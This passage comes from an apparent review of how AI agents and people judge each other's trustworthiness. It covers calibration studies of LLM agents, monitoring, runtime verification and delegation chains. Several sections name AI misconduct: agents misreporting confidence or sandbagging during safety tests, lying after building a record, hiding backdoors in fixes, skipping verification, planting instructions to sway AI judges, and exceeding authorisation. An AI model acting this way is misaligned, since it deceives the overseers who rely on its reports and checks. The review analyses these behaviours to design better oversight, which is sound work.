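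σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is small if the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small if it has too much.

One of the questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. An overcautious model takes the first, and a reckless one takes the third.

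The researchers increased or decreased four propensities, including risk aversion and readiness to answer without knowing, in models from six families. Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. The researchers wrote easy questions to measure propensities so that ability would make little difference. It is less clear how much propensities matter on hard tasks when nobody has deliberately changed them.

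### People as trustees

Researchers at Delft University of Technology call a machine's trust in a person "artificial trust". Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, divide it into beliefs about competence and willingness, much as Castelfranchi and Falcone divided trust. A machine can't observe either directly, so it has to infer a person's inner traits from behaviour. They use three traits from organisational psychology:

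- **Ability**, which might show in how quickly and accurately someone works.
- **Benevolence**, or wanting to do good to the trustor, which might show in helping a teammate.
- **Integrity**, or keeping to principles the trustor accepts, which might show in telling the truth about whether a job is finished.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested these cues on 54 people in an online supermarket game. Two artificial agents asked for different products, and the player chose which one to help, then could fetch the product, lie about it or give up. The researchers compared the game's logs with measures of success and players' ratings of their own trustworthiness. The results suggested that all three kinds of cue mattered, but that trustworthiness depended mainly on the players' strategies and how they weighed drawbacks against benefits.

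A machine could easily misjudge a player in this game. Someone who gives up on a distant product to fetch three nearby ones may look unable or unwilling to help, but may be doing what they think is best for the team. The mistake can be hard to correct, because a machine that stops asking this player for distant products will never see them fetch one. A profile built in the morning could also overrate an operator who is tired by evening, because Ali and colleagues' allocation method doesn't track workload and fatigue, as other methods they review do.

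It is hard even to measure how often a machine makes such mistakes. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, point out that there is no independent record of how trustworthy a person is. People may misjudge themselves, and researchers risk confirming their own definition of trustworthiness when they also choose the measures and design the game. The paper instead proposes judging a machine by the results of its decisions, compared with those of machines that always trust, never trust or trust at random.

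Estimating willingness also threatens people's privacy. The machine needs a record of how long someone took over each job, whom they helped and whether they told the truth. Centeio Jorge and colleagues cite one earlier system that used video of people's social cues. An employer could use such a record to set pay or decide whom to dismiss, and a sudden slowdown might reveal an illness. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah argue that giving a trustor full access to a trustee's intentions would threaten privacy, and their argument is much stronger for a courier than for a vehicle. A team can reduce the harm by keeping only what it needs to assign the next task, and by letting people see and correct their profiles. Corrections would also help with misjudgement, since the player could explain the three nearby products.

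### Who can do it alone, and who can help

Ali and colleagues' method gives each task to one agent, but teammates often do a job together. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues introduced interdependence analysis, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues plan to use in their model. A designer splits a job into subtasks and, for each one, rates whether each team member could do it alone, do it alone but not reliably, contribute with help, or not do it at all. The designer also rates whether each member's help would be essential, make the work more reliable, make it faster, or be impossible.

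Repairing a software fault might look like this, with the coding agent doing as much as it can:

| Subtask | Coding agent | Programmer as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Can do it alone | Could make it faster by passing on the user's report |
| Find the cause | Can do it alone, but not reliably | Could catch a wrong diagnosis |
| Decide how the program should behave instead | Needs help | Essential, because only the programmer knows what the users want |
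| Edit the code | Can do it alone | Can't usefully help |

An overall score for fault repair would hide the third row, where the agent will get stuck or guess if nobody is available to answer its question. The analysis also shows that the programmer can catch a wrong diagnosis only if the agent shows it before editing the code. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask what each teammate must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other's work wherever they depend on each other.

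The ratings can be no more accurate than the designer's knowledge. A designer who wrongly believes that the agent diagnoses faults reliably will see no reason to have the programmer check its diagnoses.

### An agent that can't combine its skills

These methods all assume that someone can list the capabilities a task needs and score them separately. Suppose a coding agent passes tests of diagnosis and editing, each at level 0.7. A new fault requires only 0.6 of each, so trust is 1 under the capability model. But the agent fails every time. While diagnosing the fault, it discovers that another program depends on the format of the faulty function's output. By the time it edits the function, it has lost track of this, and it changes the format.

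No pair of scores can fit these results, because the failures require at least one capability to be below 0.6 and the separate tests put both at 0.7 or higher. The 2021 update rule handles this case badly. After the first failure, it reduces both lower limits from 0.7 to 0.6. If the upper limits are 1, trust in the agent for an editing job at level 0.7 falls from 1 to 0.75, although nothing is wrong with its editing, while trust for the job it has just failed stays at 1.

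An engineer can correct the profile by adding a third capability, such as carrying findings from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues already have a scale for managing several thought processes at once. But the engineer may not learn that the profile lacks a capability until the agent fails a whole task.

A tester can check whether an agent that handles each step of a task can also handle the whole task by comparing its success rates on the two. If an agent completes each of four steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it should complete the whole task 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. A rate close to 81% means the failures are ordinary slips adding up. If the agent completes the task only 50% of the time, something is going wrong between the steps, or the steps are harder in context than in isolation.

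Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much separate scores miss. They tried predicting success without training, by converting the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a probability and averaging the results. For the model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), the four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their average is 0.67, which hides that the model would probably fail because of the second scale. Multiplying them, as Ali and colleagues do, gives 0.07.

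The best of the averages that Zhou and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar tasks. A predictor that learned how much weight to give each demand reached 0.80. The main predictor, which can also learn that certain demands are harder in combination, reached 0.84. Combinations may explain only part of the improvement from 0.80 to 0.84, since the main predictor can also learn that a single demand suddenly matters more above a certain level.

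Most of these questions call for one answer, and few involve the long sequences of actions that LLM agents carry out, so ignoring combinations of demands could matter more for agents. A profile is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't do a task than that it can. Lacking one skill can be enough to make an agent fail, but an agent that has all the required skills still needs a trial on a whole job with a similar mix of demands.

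## Self-assessment: whether agents know what they can do

Asking an agent what it can do takes much less work than building a capability profile, which requires a lot of testing. A delivery vehicle can estimate its own chance of reaching a customer, and a programmer can ask a coding agent how likely it is to fix a fault. The agent may also have information nobody else has, such as which repairs it has already tried. But its answer can be useless even if it is accurate in one respect.

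### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its observed success rate. A well-calibrated agent completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of completing. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

Suppose coding agents C and D each attempt ten tasks and complete five. C predicts a 50% chance of success on every task. D predicts 95% on the five tasks it later completes and 85% on the five it later fails.

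| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.36 |

To find the expected calibration error, a tester groups tasks by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. D's gaps are 5 and 85 percentage points, so its error is 0.45. AUROC again measures ranking, in this case how often the agent gives a completed task higher confidence than a failed one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

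C is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate between tasks it will finish and tasks it won't, while D discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. C's answers are more useful to a manager who wants to know how many of the ten tasks will be finished. If the manager can hand over only five tasks, D's answers are more useful because choosing by them will give five successes. Choosing by C's answers is the same as choosing at random and would give two or three.

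### How a planning robot calculates its confidence

Some robots plan with an explicit model, which lets them calculate their confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses Markov decision processes. These models list the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A program called a solver turns the model into a policy, a rule for what to do in each state.

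The Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework divides an agent's confidence into five factors. Its example agent is a driverless doughnut truck that has to cross a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. In one version, the truck gains 1,000 points for reaching the customer, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step.

| Factor | Question | Worked-out calculation? |
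|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Does the model capture what the user wants? | No |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | No |
| Solver quality | Does the solver find a good enough policy? | Yes |
| Outcome assessment | Is the policy likely to produce acceptable results? | Yes |
| Past experience | What do earlier tasks suggest about this one? | No |

For outcome assessment, the truck simulates the trip many times and records its total reward each time. The user sets the lowest acceptable total. If this is zero, the truck has to arrive within ten steps, because ten steps cost as much as the delivery earns. U is the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting zero for runs that fall short. L is the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that exceed it. The score runs from −1 to 1:

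outcome score = (U − L) / (U + L)

If a task has an even chance of ending at +25 or −5, U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. The score isn't the probability of success, since the robot succeeds only half the time. A task with a 99% chance of +5 and a 1% chance of −99 also scores 0.67, despite its small risk of disaster. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and describe alternatives, including one that ignores the size of gains and losses and would give these two tasks 0 and 0.98.

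A robot can plan well and still get a low score. On one map, a truck with the best possible policy failed slightly more often than it succeeded in 10,000 simulated runs, so its score was negative. Scores were higher on maps with more escape routes.

Solver quality matters because the truck may have to use a quick approximate solver when finding the best policy for a large map would take too long. The calculation compares this solver with a slower, trusted one.

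1. In advance, engineers run the trusted solver on many practice maps. They train a model to predict the distribution of rewards that the trusted solver would earn on a new map.
2. Before a trip, the truck simulates its own solver on the actual map.
3. A program compares the two distributions. It considers how much they overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the full range of rewards.

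The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the truck's solver is as good as the trusted one. In one test, on a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked at least six steps ahead did about as well as a trusted solver that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. The good record of a truck that had driven only on the small network would not have revealed this problem.

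The outcome score depends on how good the solver is, because the simulated runs follow whatever policy the solver found. When a solver stopped before finishing its calculations, the outcome score fell to −1 on a map that a truck with a finished policy could cross. A user who saw only the −1 would attribute it to the map rather than to the solver.

### The factors that remain unsolved

Israelsen and colleagues discuss ways to calculate the other three factors but don't have a complete method for any of them.

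A robot could check whether its model is valid by testing whether its logs fit the model's predictions. But it has no logs from a new place before its first trip there. This test is also harder when the model is a neural network or a simulator whose transition probabilities nobody can write out.

Checking that a robot is aligned with user intent requires checking both its rewards and its model. Researchers have methods for estimating whether the rewards match a user's preferences, but no general way to check whether the model includes everything the user cares about. If the doughnut truck's model doesn't represent damage to the doughnuts, no choice of rewards will make the truck drive gently. Researchers also can't compare the robot's model with a single correct version, because many different models can describe the same task equally well.

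Past experience should include lessons from other tasks and other robots. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush instead. Another company's truck may have discovered this, but the first truck's model has no way to represent the information, and it is unclear how much the change in tactics should lower that truck's confidence.

These gaps weaken the two scores that a robot can calculate, because both depend on the model being accurate. If the model understates the charge that a trip uses on a freezing night, both scores will be too optimistic, as a formal proof would be.

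### Reassessment when the world departs from prediction

A robot can catch some of these errors by comparing its predictions with what it observes during the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose a method that recalculates confidence only when an observation is surprising enough. (Their earlier work found that reports made before a task helped operators decide when to rely on a robot.)

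The robot simulates the task before starting and stores what it expects to observe at each step. As it works, it calculates a surprise index for each step, which is the total probability of all the observations less likely than the one it made. Suppose it expects to see no craters with a probability of 60%, one with 30%, two with 7% and three with 3%. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so two craters would make the robot simulate the rest of the task again from its present position and report its new confidence. In this example the robot would repeat the simulation one time in ten even if the map were right, but an unnecessary repeat only takes some computing time.

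The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to choose one of three delivery points while avoiding craters and dust. In a fixed environment, reassessing made no difference compared with assessing once at the start, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved during the trip, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than the others. Its confidence rose when the researchers removed obstacles and fell when they added them.

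The test favoured the method because the robot monitored craters and dust, the only things the researchers changed, and its model of how it moved was otherwise exact. A robot that monitors only craters will not detect that its battery is draining too fast.

### Asking a language model

An LLM agent usually has no explicit model of its task to simulate, so researchers ask it to estimate its chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better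 at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved over successive versions.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the results of its earlier ones. It could accept or decline each contract. If it accepted, it gained $1 for success or lost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

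GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although its discrimination did not improve. Declining contracts can raise a model's profits because it uses the discrimination the model already has. If a model accepts the half it is most confident about and completes 65% of them, it earns 0.65 − 0.35 = 30 cents per contract accepted, or 15 cents per contract offered. A model with no discrimination would still earn nothing if it declined just as many.

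Across the models, decisions were roughly rational given the stated confidence. The models accepted bad contracts because their estimates were too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 larger software tasks and reported their confidence after every action. Only four were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing a task than after their first action. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would complete, which helped at first. They then slowly became more confident on tasks they would fail, which removed the advantage. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

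### Before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues studied 100 harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run code. Before the work, it saw only the task and the project, and afterwards it also saw the proposed fix. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

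| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

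All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had less information then. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, a model gave a web browser change a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy fix, it gave 82%, but the fix failed.

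Confidence usually fell during the work, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Its AUROC at three quarters was only 0.52, close to chance. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

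Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for successful and failed fixes, by 11 and 12 points. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failed fixes: Gemini by 18 points, compared with 5 for successful ones, and Claude by 16, compared with 8. This suggests that these two models found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52 for GPT.

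### Evidence from later in 2026

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages describe older agents. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports results for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model estimated its chance of completing a command-line task before starting, then attempted the task up to 32 times.

| Average confidence minus success rate | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
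|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, far less than the 35 to 77 points that the three models in the February study showed before starting work. Part of the reason is that GLM-5.2 succeeds more often. It completed about 73% of attempts on the easier benchmark, so it could have been overconfident by at most 27 points, while GPT-5.2-Codex could have been overconfident by up to 65. Both models were overconfident by about half of the maximum possible.

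Suvarna and colleagues don't measure discrimination, but one of their examples shows why a trustor shouldn't compare different models by their stated confidence. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of completing the same task, but GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) found that agents' confidence at the end of a task distinguished success from failure well. Five open-weight models researched difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Their confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but no more than 0.60 halfway through. Early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agents later abandoned. On command-line tasks, where earlier steps are harder to undo, three models had higher halfway AUROCs, of 0.66 to 0.78.

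These results are much better than those in the February study, where the AUROC after the work was between 0.51 and 0.58. The models and tasks were different, but access to evidence may also explain some of the gap. The agents that Li and colleagues tested had seen the results of their own searches and commands, while the reviewers in February could only read the code. The newer agents were still badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 77% halfway through the research tasks and a success rate of 31%.

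An agent may also recognise that a task is impossible and carry on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 tasks such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 84% of the 64 impossible tasks, but it also stopped properly, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 41%. In another part of the study, they changed the agent's instructions and surrounding software to reward stopping. On customer-service tasks, the improvement didn't carry over to new cases, and the share of possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%.

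### Whether statistics can repair overconfidence

A trustor who knows that an agent is overconfident can correct for it. If the agent succeeds at 40% of the tasks for which it states 90% confidence, the trustor can read "90%" as 40%. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to the observed success rate.

This works very well for calibration. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking for bugs had reduced the error only to 0.30, and it cost more. Calibration is also useful, as the contract experiment showed, because a model can make much better decisions by lowering its estimates, even if it learns nothing new about which tasks it can do.

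But the correction doesn't change discrimination, because AUROC depends only on the order in which an agent ranks its tasks, and a correction curve that always rises preserves that order. Applying a correction to agents C and D shows the difference.

| | Before correction | After correction | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 50% for every task | 50% for every task | 0.5 |
| Agent D | 95% or 85% | 100% or 0% | 1 |

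D becomes an ideal adviser because it already ranked the tasks correctly, while C doesn't change. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, much closer to C's than to D's. A calibration error of 0.01 doesn't show that a manager could use the corrected estimates to decide which fixes to accept, because predicting 35% for all 100 tasks would have given an error of zero.

The correction also needs past results from the same model on similar tasks. A curve fitted to GLM-5.2 would turn Qwen3.5-9B's 88% into a high number for a task it never completed. The curve can go out of date when the operator changes the model or gives it harder work. If only the trustor applies the correction, an agent that decides for itself whether to continue will still use the inflated figure.

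Improving discrimination takes new evidence or a better judge. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried training. After each attempt, a small model received a reward for the accuracy of its stated confidence c:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report earns the most on average. If the true chance of success is 30%, reporting 30% earns an average of 0.79, while reporting 90% earns 0.43.

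On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, this training raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of the gain had little to do with self-knowledge, since a predictor using only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both factors, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model was near chance. In live tests, the model learned to recognise tasks it would usually fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

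### Agents with a reason to misreport

Nothing in the experiments described so far rewarded lying, so the errors may have been honest. But an agent that bids for work gains by exaggerating its chances of success. An agent could also understate its chances to avoid a job or to hide an ability during a safety test.

Hathidara's reward makes honest reporting an agent's best choice only if the agent has nothing larger at stake. Suppose the formula pays in dollars and a vehicle has a 30% chance of delivering. Claiming 90% costs the vehicle an average of 36 cents compared with reporting 30%. If the false claim also wins a booking worth $10, the vehicle still gains by lying. The penalty for a false report has to be larger than what the agent can gain from it.

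It is harder to catch an agent understating its ability, because an agent that reports a 5% chance of success may never get the task, leaving no result to compare with its report. Where failure would do little damage, a trustor can reduce this problem by sometimes assigning tasks at random, whatever the agent reports.

Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, which they took as evidence that the reports are sincere. This is some evidence, but a model pretending to be incapable would also decline the work. They also point out that an agent needs accurate self-knowledge to fake a particular test score. An overconfident agent aiming for exactly 60% will miss more questions than it planned, and a tester might notice that its score is too low. Better calibration would therefore make a dishonest agent harder to detect, even though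 it would also make an honest agent more useful.

Statistical correction offers little protection against deliberate misreporting, because it only works if a stated 90% means the same tomorrow as it did last month. An agent could report honestly on 300 small jobs and then lie about an important one, as the eBay sellers built up good ratings before trying to sell a fake painting.

A planning robot's self-assessment is easier to audit than a language model's. A trustor with a copy of the robot's model and solver can rerun the simulations and compare the scores, but a language model's estimate comes from no such repeatable calculation. The trustor can ask a different model that isn't a candidate for the job, though it may have biases of its own. In a small test of 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both overestimated, on average, how likely their own and each other's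 fixes were to succeed. GPT gave its own fixes an average 74% chance and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

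## Progress and delivery: checks made once the work has begun

A programmer who receives a fix from a coding agent can check the fix itself instead of relying on the agent's confidence. If the fix works, the agent's record and test scores no longer matter for this fault. Inspecting one result usually takes less work than finding out what an agent can do in general, so judging agents only by what they deliver, without the earlier checks, can seem sufficient.

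Letting any agent attempt a task and then checking the result is sensible when the check is easy and accurate, and a failed attempt wastes only the time needed to try again. For example, the owner of a safe with no alarm can let anybody try the lock, because the owner can easily see whether the door has opened. This would be a terrible way to choose a surgeon, because a failed operation can injure or kill the patient.

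### What each check costs

An example with invented figures shows when it pays to check before the work, after it, or both. A firm's coding agent repairs 80% of the faults it receives. A person can repair any of them for $40, and a bad fix that reaches customers costs $200. The firm has two checks available:

- **Before the work**, a $3 trial on a similar fault. It flags 75% of the faults that the agent would fail to repair, and wrongly flags 10% of those it would repair. A person repairs the flagged faults.
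- **After the work**, a $5 inspection. It catches 90% of bad fixes and accepts all the good ones. A person redoes the rejected fixes.

With inspection alone, a person redoes 18% of the fixes and 2% reach customers with a mistake, so the average cost per fault is:

5 + 0.18 × 40 + 0.02 × 200 = $16.20

With the trial alone, a person repairs 23% of the faults, and 5% reach customers with a bad fix:

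3 + 0.23 × 40 + 0.05 × 200 = $22.20

The table adds the cost of using both checks or neither, and shows what happens when the circumstances change.

| Situation | Neither | Trial only | Inspection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $40.00 | $22.20 | $16.20 | $18.85 |
| Each failed attempt also does $100 of permanent damage | $60.00 | $27.20 | $36.20 | $23.85 |
| Inspection costs $20 | $40.00 | $22.20 | $31.20 | $30.40 |
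| Inspection catches only 30% of bad fixes | $40.00 | $22.20 | $35.40 | $23.65 |

In the original situation, the trial isn't worth adding, because inspection would catch most of the failures the trial would prevent. But inspection comes too late to prevent permanent damage, so once a failed attempt does more than about $18 of such damage, the firm should use both checks. When inspection is expensive or misses most mistakes, the trial alone is cheapest.

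The figures in the last column hold only if inspection catches the same share of bad fixes whether or not the firm ran a trial first. If both checks rely on the same tests, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and doing both will achieve much less than those figures show.

Each of the difficult situations occurs in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 as irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, but some describe losses that later inspection cannot repair.

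Checking work can also take more effort than doing it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model found 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 software projects. By late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. If the remaining 21,119 were equally accurate, about 1,900 would be false alarms, but someone would have to review them all to find out which.

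Inspection can miss mistakes, and Tomašev and colleagues note that some are discovered long after a delegator has accepted the work. They also warn of agents that deliberately hide a backdoor, a concealed way into the software, in a fix that otherwise works. Testing whether the fix works won't reveal the backdoor.

### Watching the work in progress

A delegator who can't wait for the result can monitor the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe five choices about how to monitor it, illustrated here with a coding agent.

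| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | Outcome: whether the finished fix works | Process: commands, intermediate versions and spending |
| How to check it | Indirect: look for changes in the shared project files | Direct: ask the agent for updates, or receive them automatically |
| How much of the agent to examine | Opaque: only its inputs and outputs | Transparent: its reasoning, decision rules and memory |
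| How to handle its data | Open: the agent reveals everything it used | Private: the agent proves a property of its work without revealing the data |
| How far to follow the work | One link: only the agent that the delegator hired | A chain: signed reports on the agents that this agent hired |

Process monitoring uses more resources than checking the outcome, but it can catch failures that the outcome doesn't show. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for several shortcuts, including skipping a verification step. If the agent happens to get the right answer anyway, only a record of its actions will show that it skipped the step.

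More access to an agent doesn't always give better evidence, because a language model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision. A log of the agent's commands shows less about its plans but is harder to misread.

The private option is for work on sensitive data, such as medical records. An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the records. This takes extra computation, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer revealing the data when it isn't sensitive.

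Under the proposal, the parties would agree on monitoring before the work starts, including how often the agent reports and who can see its logs. The response to a problem would depend on whether the task is reversible. If a draft report is going badly, software can hand it to another agent automatically. If an agent is mishandling a bank transfer, the system should stop it or call a person. Switching agents has drawbacks, and a task could pass repeatedly between mediocre agents, so the proposal includes waiting periods before an agent can bid again.

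### Checking a run against a formal rule

Runtime verification automates part of this monitoring. An engineer writes a formal rule about the order of events, and a program checks the agent's actions against the rule as they happen.

For example, the rule might be that a coding agent must not report a fix as finished unless the tests have passed since its last edit. The monitor needs to store only whether the tests have passed since that edit.

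| Event | Have the tests passed since the last edit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the faulty function | No | No violation so far |
| The tests pass | Yes | No violation so far |
| The agent tidies another line | No | No violation so far |
| The agent reports that it has finished | No | Violation |

The fix may well work, since tidying a line rarely breaks anything. The violation means only that nobody has tested the version the agent delivered.

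Many such rules use the words "always" and "eventually", which Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains for TLA+, a language for modelling software designs. A monitor can report a breach of "the agent always leaves the database alone" at once, but it can't confirm that the agent has kept the rule until the run ends. It can confirm "the agent eventually runs the tests" as soon as the agent runs them, but it can't report a breach while the agent is still working, because the agent might run them later. A useful rule therefore sets a deadline, after which the monitor can report a breach.

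Runtime verification needs no model of how the agent chooses its actions, so it is much easier to apply to an LLM agent than a proof of ability. Some of its measured results are good. Wang, Poskitt and Sun reported in 2025 that the rules in their AgentSpec system prevented unsafe executions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases, and that checking the rules took only milliseconds. When a language model wrote the rules, they identified about 87% of risky code. These figures measure how well the rules prevent harm, and an agent could obey every rule and still fail to repair the fault.

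A monitor can check only the events it receives. If the agent runs a script that changes ten files, the log may contain only the command that ran the script. A monitor that reads the log after each command will detect a database deletion only after it has happened, so it has to intercept irreversible commands before they run.

### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Someone also has to be able to tell whether a task is finished. Under Tomašev and colleagues' contract-first rule, a delegator keeps splitting a task until every part can be checked by an available method, such as an automatic test or a formal proof.

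Suppose a shop wants an agent to improve its website. That goal is too vague to verify, so the shop splits the job into making every page load within two seconds, repairing broken links and making the home page more attractive. Software can check the loading times and the links, but the home page's attractiveness is a matter of taste, however finely the shop splits the job. For subjective work, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to say what they want and give feedback over several rounds.

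Splitting a task can also hide a failure in the finished work. An agent could meet the two-second target by removing the product photographs, and every separate check would pass. The shop still needs someone to look at the finished site. Agreeing on and checking each extra part also takes work, so Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, low-risk tasks from the procedure.

They describe four ways to verify that an agent has completed a task:

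- **Direct inspection.** The delegator examines the result, for example by running the software's tests. This requires access to the result and enough skill to judge it.
- **A third party.** A specialist agent, a human expert or a panel examines it instead. The delegator then has to trust the auditor.
- **Cryptographic proof.** The agent proves that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. This doesn't show that it was the right program to run.
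- **A verification game.** Several agents judge the result, and those who agree with the majority share a reward.

The game works best if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, independently, will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which makes shared mistakes a real concern. A dishonest agent might also hide instructions in its work to manipulate AI judges.

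Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent pay a deposit before starting, to help settle disagreements. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and puts up a matching deposit. A panel can then decide the dispute. An error found after that period still lowers the agent's reputation, but the agent may owe nothing. For example, a shop that discovers in December that a fix from June can't handle Christmas traffic may be too late to get its money back.

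### When A delegates to B and B to C

An agent may pass on part of its work. Suppose a shop (A) hires a coding agent (B) to repair its checkout page, and B hires a database agent (C) to speed up one query. Tomašev and colleagues would have the parties verify the work in this order:

1. C gives B the faster query, with a signed statement about the work.
2. B verifies the query and builds it into the repair.
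3. B delivers the repair to A, together with the signed statements.
4. A verifies B's own work, then checks the statements for evidence that B verified C's.

A has no contract with C, so if the query loses orders, A claims against B, and B can claim against C. Monitoring during the job follows the same chain. B monitors C and sends A signed reports on C's progress, so A is monitoring how well B monitors C.

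B can sign a report without having checked anything. If B inspects C's work only half the time, and catches 90% of the mistakes when it does, 55% of C's mistakes will reach A with a valid signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which helps only if the certifier finds out what B routinely does.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some hierarchies of agents completed more tasks as the number of levels grew, but also broke their authorisation limits more often. A delegator who checked only completion would have preferred the deeper hierarchies. Tomašev and colleagues propose "firebreaks", points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

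The scheme is a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment that tests whether it catches more failures than simpler arrangements, or whether the savings would exceed the overhead of the contracts and signatures.

### Proving that the result is right

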